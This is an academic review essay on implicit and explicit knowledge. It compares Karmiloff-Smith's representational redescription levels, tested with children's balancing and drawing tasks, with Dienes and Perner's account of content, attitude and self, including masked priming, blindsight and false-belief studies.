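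Only one in five of Spensley's four-year-olds could balance all four small blocks, so most had no complete procedure to recode. Yet they preferred to place a block near its middle, and like the older children they took longer when the point of balance was further out. Spensley had reasoned that children who worked purely by feel would take equally long over every block. The times alone are weak evidence against this, because a child who starts at a random point is on average about 25% further from a point halfway to one end than from the middle, and so could take longer even when working by feel. The preference for the middle is stronger evidence. It suggests that children may have an idea about the middle alongside balancing by feel from early on, and that how stubbornly they stick to it changes at 5 or 6.

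Spensley's warm-up may have encouraged that preference, though. She first asked every child to balance an evenly weighted block on the bar, and such a block balances at its middle. Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder had only asked children to stand one cylinder on another.

Differences in materials may explain some of the other disagreements too. Spensley mentions a study by Joiner and colleagues that also found smooth improvement, but it used only blocks with visible weights. A child who believes that blocks balance at their middle has a reason to make an exception for a block with a lump on one end. The child has no such reason when the weight is hidden, so the belief should cause the most errors with those blocks.

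A dip in success would not prove that knowledge had changed format. Robert Siegler explained a similar decline by the rules children learn for predicting which side of a balance scale will go down. Beginners compare the number of weights on each side. More advanced children also notice how far the weights are from the centre, but have to guess when number and distance favour different sides. Experts multiply weight by distance. Suppose there are three weights at distance 2 on the left and one weight at distance 4 on the right. The products are 6 and 4, so the left side goes down. Beginners get this right because there are more weights on the left, children who have learned about distance can only guess, and experts get it right by multiplying. Success falls and then recovers, even though the children only gain knowledge. McClelland also trained a simple neural network on balance problems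 and reproduced transitions in children's judgements about weight and distance.

The rule about the middle could work in the same way. Most things that a young child handles are roughly even, so "put the middle on the bar" is a good generalisation, and a child who has just learned it will fail on blocks with hidden weights until experience corrects it. Dixon (2007) treats theory revision, which responds to errors, and redescription, which builds on successes, as separate ways of learning. Children may do both in the block task, forming the idea about the middle from earlier successes and correcting it after later failures. Much of the later research describes children as having no theory or a centre theory, and leaves open how the theory arose. Weber, Reuter and Leuchter (2020), in *The Impact of a Construction Play on 5- to 6-Year-Old Children's Reasoning*, studied how building games affect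 children's reasoning about stability.

### Which children learn from others

A child's level describes more than past performance if it predicts something that was not used to assign it. Pine and Messer tested this in *Group collaboration effects and the explicitness of children's knowledge* with 103 children aged 5 to 7. They classified the children on the beam task, put them in groups with others at the same level or at different levels, and then tested them individually. More children improved after working with children at different levels than with children at the same level, but children with a centre theory did not show this benefit.

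I find no better evidence than this for a distinct level in the middle.

Karmiloff-Smith had described children at this point as closed to outside information, and the beam task identified some who were. The task is weaker evidence for how they became that way, because anyone who is sure of a wrong theory may resist other people's arguments, whether the theory came from recoding a procedure or from noticing that rulers and books balance in the middle.

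Of the 140 children in the study of explanations, 104 either could balance beams but not explain how, or thought that everything balanced in the centre. Pine and Messer had all 104 watch an experimenter balance the beams correctly, and had about half of them also try to explain what they saw. Significantly more of the children who tried to explain had improved by the final test than of those who only watched.

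This result supports Karmiloff-Smith's interest in verbal access, but it fits less well with her view that change normally comes from within after a period of success, because here adults prompted the change and some of the children held a wrong theory. The measure may also have favoured the group that explained. If a child's level depends partly on what they say, practice in talking about beams can raise it without much change in what they know.

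Butler extended this approach to counting, particularly the principle that the last number counted gives the size of a set. Children below the implicit level gained from training in the procedure, while those at or above it gained from teaching about the concept. This result is useful for teachers, but it is not a very demanding test of the theory, because many accounts of learning also imply that children should be taught to count before being told what counting is for.

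### One child, two balance tasks

Recoded knowledge should be usable outside the task in which a child acquired it. Butler tested this by giving children aged 5 to 8 both the beams and a balance scale in one session. The scale had five pegs on each side, and the child had to show a puppet all the ways to make it balance with a set of metal weights. Afterwards the experimenter asked what would happen if a weight was added to one side, or if a weight was moved further out.

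Of the 84 children assigned a level on both tasks, only 22 had the same level on each. About 13 would have matched by chance, given how many children were at each level. When Butler reduced the six levels to two, implicit and explicit, 59 children matched, against about 43 expected by chance. Most of the other 25 were at the implicit level on the beams task and the explicit level on the scale task.

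Unreliable coding can't account for all of this, since a second coder agreed with the first on 89% of levels for the beams and 78% for the scale. But the criteria differed between the tasks, because the beams required two explicit explanations about weight and the scale required only one. The scale task also ended with direct questions about weight and distance. Nearly half the children reached the explicit transition level on the scale, compared with nine on the beams.

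Butler concluded that the levels can serve as a general measure of what a child knows about balance. The figures support this only for the division between implicit and explicit knowledge, which Karmiloff-Smith thought too coarse. Of the 40 children whose knowledge was explicit on both tasks, only 17 were at the same level on both.

Verbal explanations carried over best between tasks. Of 87 children, 70 gave explicit explanations on both tasks or on neither. Butler suggests that verbal knowledge spreads across tasks, while procedures remain tied to the task on which the child learned them. Incomplete ideas also carried over, since many children talked about weight on both tasks without combining it with distance.

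The same data cast doubt on how researchers identify E1. On the beams, 19 children put the middle on the bar but gave no explicit explanation, so they were classed as "abstraction nonverbal". On the scale, ten of these 19 reached a level that requires an explicit explanation about weight. They may have learned something between the two tasks, and knowing that weight matters differs from knowing that one is following a rule about the middle. But silence about the beams was clearly poor evidence that a child had nothing to say about balance. Children can also show such knowledge without words, and in *More gestures than answers*, Pine and Messer also examined children's gestures as they explained a balance task.

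In an earlier study, Butler had tried three versions of the balance scale and could apply the levels to only one. In that version, children had to come up with their own arrangements, and some never tried an uneven one. In the other two, the experimenter set the problems, and nearly every child solved them, often within two or three moves. Butler proposed that the levels appear only where a child's beliefs limit what the child tries. If so, a researcher can make a level appear or disappear by changing the instructions.

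### People who do not exist

Karmiloff-Smith's 1990 study of drawing examined the other end of the scale, the inflexible procedure. She asked children aged 4 to 6 and 8 to 10 to draw a man, a house and an animal, and then to draw ones "that do not exist". Almost all of them changed something. The younger children changed the size or shape of a part or the whole figure, or left a part out. The older children also moved parts around, added extra ones, and mixed categories, for example by drawing a creature half human and half animal.

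She proposed that a young child draws a man by running a fixed sequence, much as a computer runs a compiled program. The child can make the head square or stop before the last part, but cannot insert anything in the middle of the sequence. To check whether the younger children simply lacked ideas, she asked eight more of them to draw a man with two heads. Seven laboriously drew a second body with its own arms and legs, and kept starting again because they didn't like the result. They did not have this trouble when drawing a house with wings.

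Spensley found several weak points in this argument. If a child can only run a drawing program as a whole, the child should not be able to change the shape of one part. Stopping the program early might leave a man with half a leg as easily as one with no legs. Children who could add wings to a finished house could also have added a head to a finished man. Karmiloff-Smith also relied mainly on the completed pictures and did not systematically record the order in which children drew the parts.

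Spensley therefore filmed 28 children, 16 of them aged 4 to 6, as each drew four men, including an ordinary man, a man with a beard and a man who did not exist. During the fourth drawing she deliberately knocked a jar of pens onto the floor, as if by accident, and asked the child to help pick them up. A child following a fixed sequence should have had to start again, but every child she interrupted carried on at once from the same place. All but two drew the beard along with the face instead of adding it at the end, and only three of the 28 drew the main parts in the same order every time.

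She did replicate Karmiloff-Smith's age difference, since only older children added new parts when drawing a man who does not exist. But just three of the twelve did so, which makes this a weak confirmation.

Perhaps the younger children had already moved beyond Level I. Spensley tested eight children between three and a half and almost five. The three youngest could not reliably draw a recognisable man, and the other five all made changes partway through. This makes it unlikely that children go through a period when they can draw a man but only in a fixed sequence. Their drawing may be somewhat rigid earlier, when they draw "tadpole" people with legs attached directly to the head. Spensley cites Cox and Parkin, who tried to help young children draw better by having them copy a figure, assemble one from pieces or follow dictated instructions. Most children improved on at least one task, but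 only a third of those who drew tadpoles or slightly more advanced figures did.

In another experiment, Spensley told 15 children aged 4 to 6 what kind of change to make, such as "too many of something", and gave two heads as an example. Only one child, a 5-year-old girl, failed any of the tasks. Asked for too many of something, she drew two men, as Karmiloff-Smith's children had, but she drew both heads and bodies before adding the faces and arms. A child who had to finish one man before starting another would not draw in that order. Spensley suspected poor planning, because the girl had left no room on the first body for a second head. The comparison with the 1990 result is not exact, since a child could also satisfy Spensley's request by drawing an extra arm.

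Children showed no sign of special difficulty when copying, either. Ten five-year-olds took an average of 99.7 seconds to copy a man with two heads and 98.9 seconds to copy a man with a hat and bow tie, items they could have added at the end.

According to Spensley, Karmiloff-Smith accepted these criticisms but kept the idea that early skills have a fixed order. She came to think drawing was an unusually difficult case, because the marks on the paper show a child where to continue. This is a good point, since a child who resumes a half-finished drawing may be using the picture as a reminder, without any internal access to the parts of the procedure. But it doesn't explain why the same children varied the order from one drawing to the next.

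Later work that Butler reviews suggests the same. Barlow and colleagues found that children drew less rigidly than the theory assumes. Butler objects that the children may already have been at a higher level because the objects were familiar. This objection is hard to test without a measure of the children's level that doesn't depend on how flexibly they draw. Hollis and Low taught children to draw pretend people and found that this did not help them draw pretend houses, so flexibility in drawing one kind of thing need not extend to another.

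Even the level of the younger children in the 1990 study is uncertain. Spensley attributes their drawings to Level I procedures. Thomas and Johnson attribute them to a first redescription, which had given the children some flexibility but left the order of the parts fixed. The drawings fit either account because the theory does not specify how much flexibility a child needs to leave Level I.

### What has a level?

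The 1974 study supports Karmiloff-Smith's view that a child can be at different levels in different tasks. Of the children who balanced blocks, 22 also built toy railway circuits, and a child who was testing a theory in one task might care only about success or failure in the other.

Butler's results are harder to reconcile with the view that a level belongs to a piece of knowledge. Weight and distance determine balance on both the beams and the scale, yet most children had different levels on the two. Knowledge of beams and knowledge of scales could begin as separate pieces at Level I, but recoding should bring them together, and the mismatch also appeared among children with explicit knowledge. Dividing the knowledge more finely would remove the mismatch, but a level would then predict nothing beyond the task used to measure it.

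A level, as measured by researchers, describes how a particular child handles a particular task at a particular time. It combines success, strategy and speech, which do not always change together. For example, a child who says that one end of a beam is heavier may still place the middle of the beam on the bar. That child has made the difference in weight explicit, but not how distance could compensate for it. A single level on the scale from I to E3 does not show which of these the child has made explicit.

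## A word flashed too briefly to see: Dienes and Perner on content, attitude and self

Dienes and Perner divide a piece of knowledge into aspects instead of assigning it a single level. They begin with the sentence "I know that this is a cat", which mentions a self ("I"), an attitude ("know") and a content ("this is a cat"). Someone can have the knowledge without representing all three. A representation of the content counts as knowledge, rather than a wish, if the person's mind uses it as a record of how things are. The mind doesn't also have to represent that this is knowledge, or whose knowledge it is.

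In one of their main examples, the word "butter" appears on a screen for about a hundredth of a second before a mask, a meaningless pattern, replaces it. The viewer reports no word, but is more likely than usual to include butter when asked to list dairy products. The psychologist Anthony Marcel reported a similar effect in 1983, when people recognised "nurse" as a word faster after a masked "doctor" than after a masked "table". Streicher and colleagues later criticised the comparison of direct and indirect tests on which many findings of this kind rest, so the butter example is safer as an illustration of the theory than as evidence for it.

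### Five steps from "butter" to "I see it"

At the least explicit step, the viewer has a state that indicates "butter" rather than "doctor" or "table", but no state that indicates that a word has appeared. Similarly, Dienes and Perner's animal detector indicates "cat" but not which cat.

The next step is predication. The viewer represents a particular event, the flash on the screen, and attributes "butter" to it. The viewer can then attribute other properties to the same event, such as being on the left.

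The viewer may also mark this content as a fact, and as present rather than past. The fact mark is needed even though people normally take what they see to be true, because a mind without it has to act on every content it holds. A child with such a mind couldn't represent a banana as a telephone without confusing the two. A separate store for pretence would let her act out the game, but to know what she is pretending, she needs to hold the pretend content among the things she knows, marked as not being a fact. The same kind of mark, for time, distinguishes "the word was 'butter'" from "the word is 'butter'".

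The last two steps add the attitude and the self.

| Newly explicit aspect | What the viewer represents | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Property | "butter" | Listing butter as a dairy product; a correct guess at the word |
| Predication | "the word on the screen is 'butter'" | Judging whether any word appeared |
| Factuality and time | "it is now a fact that the word on the screen is 'butter'" | A sincere answer to "What was the word on the screen?" |
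| Attitude | "there is knowledge of this fact" | Telling knowledge from a guess |
| Self | "I see that the word is 'butter'" | A sincere answer to "What word did you just see?" |

### Which questions the viewer can answer

In this theory, a person answers sincerely only if they represent the answer as a fact. A viewer who represents only the property "butter" can't sincerely answer "What was the word on the screen?", because they have no mental state linking "butter" to the screen. They may still guess "butter" because it comes to mind easily, so a correct answer doesn't prove that they represented the event.

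The wording of a direct test matters for the same reason. Viewers can answer "Which word was it?" from the property alone, because the question presupposes that a word appeared, whereas "Was there a word?" is about the event itself. Marcel found that viewers needed a longer interval before the mask to detect whether a word had appeared than to judge what it looked like or meant. This is surprising if people have to detect a word before they can read it, and later studies only partly replicated it. Dienes and Perner suggest that viewers in those studies had to report a property, such as which of four colour words had appeared, which may explain some of the failures. However, in one study viewers had to say whether there had been a word or a blank, and that seems to concern an event as much as Marcel's question did.

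Jim Cheesman and Philip Merikle distinguished two thresholds for perceiving a masked word. Below the objective threshold, viewers do no better than chance at saying which word appeared. Below the subjective threshold, they no longer know that they saw the word, though they may still guess it correctly. Dienes and Perner would expect viewers who represent the property but not the attitude to guess well while denying that they saw the word.

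Telling people to avoid the word is a stricter test. In an experiment that Dienes and Perner describe, Debner and Jacoby flashed a word and then asked viewers to complete a word stem with anything except that word. Viewers used the flashed word less often than people normally would after a long enough flash, but more often than normal after a very short one. The bare property would have this effect, because it brings the word to mind without identifying it as the one to avoid. A viewer who had clearly seen the word would have avoided it, so this result is harder to attribute to conscious perception than a correct guess is. But a viewer who half saw the word and was unsure of it might not have thought the instruction applied.

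The same steps apply to memory, for instance when someone read "butter" on a list ten minutes ago. If they represent only the property, they may use the word without knowing why. Predication lets them search deliberately for words from that list, though their answers will be educated guesses. If they also represent the word's appearance as a past fact, they know that it was on the list. To remember reading it there, they must also represent that they know this from their own experience. Memory researchers make the same distinction when they ask people whether they "remember" an item or just "know" that it was there.

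### The notation and the order of the steps

Dienes and Perner borrow their notation from logic. F stands for a property, here being the word "butter", and b for a particular individual, here the event on the screen (not the word). Fb means that b has the property F. The content of a piece of knowledge then has four components:

1. the property, F
2. the individual, b
3. the predication, Fb
4. the time and factuality: it is a fact at time t that Fb

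Let R be the viewer's representation "Fb is a fact". R counts as knowledge if the viewer has it, it is accurate, the viewer treats it as accurate, and it has a proper cause. These conditions can all hold without the viewer representing any of them. To make the attitude of knowing explicit, the viewer needs four metarepresentations, which are representations about R:

- **Possession:** the system has R.
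- **Accuracy:** R correctly reflects the fact that Fb.
- **Judgement:** the system takes R to be correct.
- **Proper causal origin:** the fact itself caused R through a generally reliable process, such as sight.

Nobody can represent R as accurate without first representing that R exists, so the other three depend on possession but not on each other. A true thought may be a lucky guess, and a thought produced by a reliable process can still be false. Once the self is also represented, accuracy and judgement go together, because a rational person cannot think "I believe that the word was 'butter'" and also represent that belief as false.

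Smith (1999), in *Representation and knowledge are not the same thing*, objected that the conditions conflate two standard accounts of knowledge, and that the metarepresentations therefore fail too. In *Deconstructing RTK* (short for "representational theory of knowledge"), a reply to commentators, Perner and Dienes (1999) answered that they had stated a causal account and only indicated how it relates to truth. They also doubted that defining knowledge differently would affect the implicit-explicit distinction. This seems right for content, since the first four components don't depend on any definition of knowledge. But a different definition would change what a person must represent to make the attitude explicit.

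The aspects can become explicit only in certain combinations. In the line below, an arrow means that if the aspect before it is explicit, so is everything after it:

self → attitude → factuality and time → individual and predication → property

The individual and the predication can each be explicit without the other, but neither can be explicit unless the property is too. Suppose that "butter" flashes on the left of a screen and "table" on the right, and the viewer has to point to "butter". The gesture distinguishes left from right but leaves the property implicit. To choose correctly, however, the viewer must, for each word, be in one state if it is "butter" and another if it is not. The viewer's mind therefore represents the property explicitly, even though the gesture does not.

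Barber, a commentator, offered a counterexample in which one object in a row is highlighted on each turn and a player names it. The player needs states that tell the objects apart, but no state for "highlighted", because the highlighting itself directs attention to the right object. Perner and Dienes accepted that a property can stay implicit in this way if it consists in how an object affects the observer. They still held that the player must represent some property explicitly to pick out the object. This defence is sound, but it is weaker than their original claim that the property a person knows the individual to have must itself be explicit.

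### Two representations at once

The arrows apply only within a single representation. A viewer might think "I know that something flashed", which makes self and attitude explicit, and separately represent the property "butter" without attributing it to any event. This is consistent with the arrows because the two representations are separate. The thought "I know that something flashed" could be true whatever the word was, so it is not implicit knowledge that the word was "butter".

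Perner and Dienes applied the same reasoning to a name on the tip of the tongue. Someone who thinks "I know her name" seems to represent the attitude without the content. If "know" refers to long-term memory, an explicit representation of the name exists there, even though the person can't retrieve it at the moment. If it refers to what the person can produce now, they don't yet know the name.

A patient with damage to the right occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, posed a more serious problem by doing well on direct tests of memory but badly on indirect ones. This seems impossible if explicit knowledge that "butter" was on a list always includes the property that indirect tests rely on. Perner and Dienes pointed out that the damage affected only visual priming, the benefit from having seen a word before. Priming by sound and by meaning was normal. The patient had therefore lost the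 use of a representation of what the word looked like, which the indirect test depended on, but could still use a representation of which word it was to do the direct test.

This explanation fits the details of the case, but it makes the entailments harder to test because experimenters observe performance, not individual representations. Whenever someone passes a test that needs a higher step and fails one that needs a lower step, a defender of the entailments can propose that the person used different representations in the two tests. Ruling this out would require independent evidence that the person used the same one in both.

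### What "bachelor" leaves implicit

An aspect can also be implicit in the structure of a concept. If someone tells you that a man is a bachelor, they convey that he is unmarried without saying so. Similarly, a person can represent him explicitly as a bachelor and only implicitly as unmarried. Dienes and Perner call this property-structure implicitness. It is separate from the five steps, since even a fully explicit "I know that he is a bachelor" can leave "unmarried" implicit.

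An experiment by Roberts and MacLeod suggests that people do form such unanalysed concepts. Participants learned to recognise members of a category such as "red triangles" and then saw shapes without colour. Those who had learned with full attention were good at picking out triangles as possible members, but those who had learned while distracted were rather poor at it, as though their concept had no separate part for "triangle".

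It is hard to say which facts belong to a concept's structure. Hampton (1999), in *Implicit and explicit knowledge*, noted that a bachelor is also not a vegetable, has cells containing DNA, and may well be wary of marriage. Perner and Dienes replied that a fact is implicit in a word only if the word would not mean what it does without that fact. This excludes the DNA, but it requires distinguishing what defines a concept from what is merely true of its members. They admitted that nobody had worked out how to do this, and relied on linguistic intuition. The problem is smaller for an artificial category like "red triangles", because the experimenter chooses the definition.

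Hampton also questioned whether implicit and explicit knowledge share a vocabulary. In an unpublished study, he asked people to rank properties by how important they were to defining a category, and then to rank the category's members by how typical they were. If people base typicality on the properties they explicitly consider important, those who rank the properties similarly should also rank the members similarly. He found no such relation. Much of what people know about a category may therefore be in a form quite unlike a list of properties.

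Perner and Dienes answered that their theory doesn't require representations to resemble language. A state only needs the function of indicating something, and an image or the strength of a connection in a neural network can have that function. This answers the objection that the theory needs a language-like medium, but a practical difficulty remains. If someone's knowledge of birds has no separate state for "has wings", adding a representation of an individual or of factuality cannot by itself make that knowledge explicit. The person first has to form a separate state for the property. Karmiloff-Smith proposed redescription to account for changes like this.

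In their commentary, Homer and Ramsay argued that people can work out that "bachelor" implies "unmarried" by reflection alone, whereas children who balance blocks by feel may need new concepts before they can say how they do it. They concluded that the two kinds of implicit knowledge take different forms in the mind. Perner and Dienes replied that reflection is not always enough for concepts either, and the participants who had learned "red triangles" without full attention seem to be an example.

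### Skill that resists description

A blacksmith can notice that a piece is going wrong and change the next blow without being able to say what he noticed. Brinck (1999), in *Nonconceptual content and the distinction between implicit and explicit knowledge*, used craft skills like this to argue for a third kind of knowledge. Its content is nonconceptual, meaning that the blacksmith can have it without the concepts an observer would use to describe it. According to Brinck, this content presents things well or badly but is neither true nor false, so it cannot be an explicit proposition. But craftspeople and athletes attend to it and deliberately try out improvements, so it isn't confined to a routine either.

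The reply depends on whether a person can attribute such content to a thing. An image could serve as F, so that the blacksmith represents "this piece looks like *that*" and knows that he does. His knowledge would be fully explicit and conscious, even though he could not put the image into words. Some philosophers accept such attributions, but Adrian Cussins does not. Perner and Dienes conceded that his view would be a problem for them if people can also be conscious of nonconceptual content and control it, as Brinck holds. Their own reading seems more natural for the blacksmith, because he is judging a particular piece of metal.

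Jiménez and Cleeremans (1999) objected more broadly that the theory allows only explicit knowledge to have effects. Perner and Dienes rejected this because a bare "butter" state affects what a viewer says next, and it is implicit knowledge about the event on the screen because that event caused it. A viewer who represents more aspects has a larger number of distinct states, which can lead to a wider range of behaviour.

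### From explicit knowledge to consciousness

Higher-order theories, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, explain conscious experience in terms of representations of one's own mental states. Dienes and Perner adopted a version in which these representations are thoughts. On this view, a viewer consciously sees that the word is "butter" if they also think "I see that the word is 'butter'". This thought makes the content, the attitude and the self explicit, so conscious knowledge is the most explicit kind.

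Dienes and Perner first relied on the philosopher Peter Carruthers's version, in which the person only has to be able to form the higher-order thought. Anyone who represents it as a fact that the word is "butter" can usually go on to think "I know that the word is 'butter'" without further evidence. Explicit factuality may therefore often be enough for conscious knowledge.

In their later chapter on metacognition, Dienes and Perner preferred David Rosenthal's version of the higher-order thought theory, in which the person must actually have the higher-order thought, hold it with conviction and not be aware of having inferred it. A viewer who reasons "'butter' comes to mind, so I must have seen it" is conscious of making a guess, but not of seeing the word. To be aware that they are seeing, and not just that the word is "butter", the viewer needs a third-order thought about the second-order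 one.

Some of the disagreement over unconscious perception comes from this difference between guessing a word and experiencing seeing it. Tzelgov and colleagues flashed one of eight words and found a Stroop effect, in which a colour word interferes with naming a colour, only when viewers could identify the word more often than chance. They concluded that these viewers were conscious of the word. Perner and Dienes accepted the data but argued that the viewers became conscious of the word only afterwards, when they were asked which word it was and had to guess.

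In *What's really doing the work here?* (1999), O'Brien and Opie argued that Dienes and Perner's account relies heavily on the higher-order thought theory for its explanations, which makes it less plausible and less useful. Perner and Dienes replied that the theory only links consciousness to an explicit attitude, while their own analysis explains why a sincere report needs factuality and why a bare property can influence one test and not another. In a separate comment, *Higher order thinking*, they objected that O'Brien and Opie's own theory implies that too many things are conscious.

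The first reply works for the content steps, which would still distinguish the tests even if every higher-order theory were false. But it doesn't work for consciousness, because Dienes and Perner need a higher-order theory to conclude that a viewer who can't represent "I see it" has no conscious experience of the word. Someone who thinks an experience can be conscious without any thought about it could accept the whole hierarchy and still reject that conclusion.

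### Jabbing at a dot and blinking at a light

Bruce Bridgeman briefly showed people a dot inside a rectangular frame. A frame to the right of centre makes the dot look further left than it is, and a frame to the left makes it look further right, an illusion called the induced Roelofs effect. Once the display had vanished, viewers either said which of five positions the dot had occupied or pointed to where it had been. All of them showed the illusion when they answered in words, but only half did when they pointed.

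Dienes and Perner argue that a verbal answer needs explicit factuality because it is a judgement about where the dot really is, while a hand movement needs only the dot's current position. Pointing can serve as either a movement or a statement, which might be why viewers differed. If so, the illusion should stop affecting the hand when its movement cannot be a statement. At Perner's suggestion, Bridgeman asked people to jab a lever, and the illusion no longer affected anyone's hand movements, although it still affected their verbal answers. This is some of the best evidence in the article, because the prediction came before the result.

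The effect of delay fits too. A representation with no mark for time can describe only the present, so it should be of little use later. In the early experiments, everyone showed the illusion if they had to wait eight seconds before responding. Bridgeman later found that jabs were still accurate after one second but showed a small illusion by two.

In a further experiment, Bridgeman showed people two identical dots and had them choose which one to jab. He expected the illusion to return because choosing would require explicit processing, and he thought Dienes and Perner's theory predicted the same. The illusion did not return, and the jabs only became slightly more variable. Perner and Dienes offered two explanations. The system that guides the hand may represent individual dots after all and leave only factuality implicit, or another system may simply direct it to a region of space. In their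 original article, they had said that whether this system represents predication could be tested, but this experiment did not settle the question.

A single visual system could also produce most of these results. If a frame on the right shifts a person's sense of "straight ahead" to the right, a dot at the true centre will seem to be on the left, and the person will say so. A jab made while the shift lasts will still land on the dot, because the person aims to the left of a "straight ahead" that is too far right, and the two errors cancel. If the sense of "straight ahead" recovers after the frame has gone, a delayed jab will miss to the left. The prediction about jabbing therefore supports Dienes and Perner's theory but does not rule out this simpler one.

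Marcel studied the difference between judging and guessing in G.Y., a patient with blindsight. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but can respond to some of what appears there. G.Y. detected changes in light in the blind area better when responding at once than after two or eight seconds. G.Y. also did better by blinking than by saying "yes" or "no", and better when invited to guess than when asked for a firm judgement. People with normal sight showed the same advantages for blinking and guessing when the changes were barely visible.

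In Marcel's data, guessing produced more correct detections and fewer false alarms. A greater willingness to say "yes" would have increased both, so it cannot alone explain the advantage for guessing. Dienes and Perner argue that G.Y. represented "change of illumination" without representing that a change had occurred on that trial. On their account, he had no basis for a firm judgement but could guess from whatever came to mind. This explains the pattern well, but so would the idea that deliberation adds noise to a faint signal, which could lower accuracy without any difference in what G.Y. represented.

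Cowey and Stoerig's study of monkeys with similar brain damage raised a difficulty for the hierarchy. The monkeys responded to the position of lights in their blind area but did not press the button that meant "light". The commentators Nichols and Uller took this as evidence that monkeys can represent an attitude, namely whether they are seeing something, even though they presumably cannot represent factuality. Perner and Dienes replied that monkeys may be able to represent factuality, or that the button may have meant something like "shiny" to them rather than "I see a light". The second reading is plausible, since the monkeys could choose between the buttons by representing a property alone.

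### The match with Karmiloff-Smith's levels

Dienes and Perner matched their aspects to Karmiloff-Smith's levels as follows:

| Karmiloff-Smith's level | Dienes and Perner's description |
|---|---|
| I | Procedural knowledge that leaves predication implicit |
| E1 | Predication explicit, factuality implicit |
| E2/3 | Factuality explicit, along with the source of the knowledge |

This answers their question of why E1 should count as more explicit than Level I when neither is conscious. A child at E1 can attribute two uses to the same word, such as *un*, and different processes can then refer to that word and compare its uses.

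Dienes and Perner also saw a reason for Karmiloff-Smith to merge her top two levels. They argued that explicit factuality tends to make knowledge both conscious and available to speech, so there should be no separate stage at which knowledge is conscious but cannot be put into words. But their answer to Brinck weakens this argument. If the blacksmith can be fully conscious of a quality he cannot describe, conscious knowledge without words is possible, and that is what Karmiloff-Smith originally meant by E2.

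The two accounts also differ over how knowledge changes. Karmiloff-Smith held that every recoding loses detail, while each of Dienes and Perner's steps keeps everything below it and adds something. She also held that a procedure must pass through E1 to reach the higher levels. Dienes and Perner require no such sequence, because their entailments concern what a person represents at one time. Someone who reads "butter" on a clearly lit sign can represent all the aspects at once.

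The block-balancing children pose a problem for the match. Karmiloff-Smith placed their rule that blocks balance at the middle at E1, which should leave factuality implicit. But when a block kept falling, they declared it impossible to balance, which requires explicit factuality. Dienes and Perner could reply that the statement about the block and the rule behind it are separate representations, and that only the statement is marked as a fact. To test this, an experimenter would have to find out whether a child who insists on the middle can consider that the rule might be false.

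## Children who look or gesture correctly before they can answer

Three-year-olds sometimes look at the right place during a story about false belief and then give the wrong answer. Dienes and Perner applied their account to this mismatch. In these stories, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, another character moves it, and the child has to say where the first character will look for it. Children under four typically name the place where the object really is, while from about four they name the place where the character left it. The psychologist Hannes Rakoczy points out that children begin to solve belief tasks that look very different at around the same age, so the wrong answers are unlikely to result from the details of one story.

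### Looking at one place and pointing to the other

In *Implicit understanding of belief* (1994), Wendy Clements and Josef Perner acted out such a story and recorded both where children looked and what they answered. The character left an object at location A, and it ended up at location B without his seeing. When he was about to come back for it, the experimenter wondered aloud where he would look, then paused, giving the child time to look towards the place where he might appear. After the pause, the experimenter asked directly where he would go.

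Children began looking to the correct place at about 2 years 11 months, roughly a year before they answered correctly. Most children around the age of three looked towards the empty location A but pointed to B when they answered the question. The glance is an indirect test of what they know, and the question is a direct one. Each child took both tests within moments, so differences between children can't explain the gap. A child might still look at A only because they remember first seeing the object there. A comparison story in which the character watches the object move, and so should go to B, helps to test this possibility.

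In a 1996 study by Clements and Perner, children had to move a welcome mat to the place where the returning character would arrive. Children who moved the mat without prompting tended to put it at A. Those who needed prompting, and so moved it later, put it at B. Dienes and Perner saw a parallel with Bridgeman's experiments, in which a visual illusion affected delayed jabs at a dot but not immediate ones. The parallel is limited because Bridgeman set the delay himself, whereas the children in effect chose their own. The children who hesitated may simply have followed the story less well. To show that delay itself matters, an experimenter would have to choose at random which children wait.

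Garnham and Perner (2001) used a house with two slides, each leading to a box, and children moved a mat to give the character a soft landing. Every child saw a false-belief story and a comparison story. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* (Barone, Wenzel and colleagues, 2022) reports that more children chose correctly in both stories than wrongly in both when judged by where they looked or moved the mat, but not when judged by their spoken answers. However, 24 of the 47 children moved the mat to the full box both times, so for about half of them the character's mistake made no visible difference to where they put it.

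### An expectation about no particular occasion

Dienes and Perner explained the early glances by learned association. People usually look for things where they last put them, and a child who has seen this many times can complete the pattern when part of it occurs again, much as a trained neural network fills in the missing part of a familiar input. This produces a mental state with a content like "character at A", which can direct the child's eyes or trigger an action that is already prepared. Dienes and Perner say that predication is implicit in this state, because the child can have it without attributing anything to this particular character on this particular trip.

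Like the bare "butter" state, this one can't support a sincere answer to a question. It also doesn't help a child who stops to check, because nothing in the child's mind represents that the character will come out anywhere. That would explain why the unprompted children did better with the mat.

On this account, children must understand causes to answer correctly. The character will go to A because he left the object there and did not see it move, and if he had seen it move he would go to B. Comparing what happened with what might have happened requires explicit factuality.

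From this, Dienes and Perner made a prediction about an altered story that Perner and other colleagues had used in 1987. The character puts the object in B himself and asks a friend to move it to A, but the friend forgets, so the character wrongly believes it is at A. People usually look for things where they last put or saw them, which in this story is B. They less often look where they told someone to put them, which is A. Children who rely on such patterns should therefore look at A less often than in the usual story. Clements found this in 1995, while spoken answers were about as good as before. The result supports Dienes and Perner, since a story that was merely harder to follow should have made the answers worse too. But if most of the children already answered wrongly, their answers had little room to get worse.

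They also predicted that explaining why the character is mistaken should mainly improve what children say, while repeatedly watching him go to A should mainly improve where they look. *Promoting the Transition from Implicit to Explicit Understanding* (Clements, Rustin and McCallum, 2000) describes a training study. Dienes and Perner, citing an earlier version of it, report that explanations affected children's spoken answers and that watching did not, but they had no matching data on looking. This leaves open the prediction about looking, which is the more distinctive one because most theories would expect explanations to help children answer questions.

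### Betting on the answer

Correct looking might also reflect a weak hunch. A child could half suspect that the character will go to A, glance there, but then give a different answer that seems safer. Dienes and Perner acknowledged that nobody could ask three-year-olds whether they were conscious of the knowledge behind a glance.

Ted Ruffman and colleagues (2001), in *Does eye gaze indicate implicit knowledge of false belief?*, had children bet counters on where the character would appear. A child with a hunch about A should hedge by putting some counters on each place. But children who looked towards A and answered B bet confidently on B. They seemed sure of the wrong answer and seemed to give no weight to whatever had made them look towards A.

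The children's bets are good evidence that they had no hunch they could weigh up, which also fits the claim that the attitude of knowing is implicit. But the bets don't show what the glance expresses, since a child who looks at A from habit, with no idea about the character's mind, would place the same bets. The bets also don't show that the children would have recognised their own hunches, because betting and answering may both depend on a single judgement about where the character will go.

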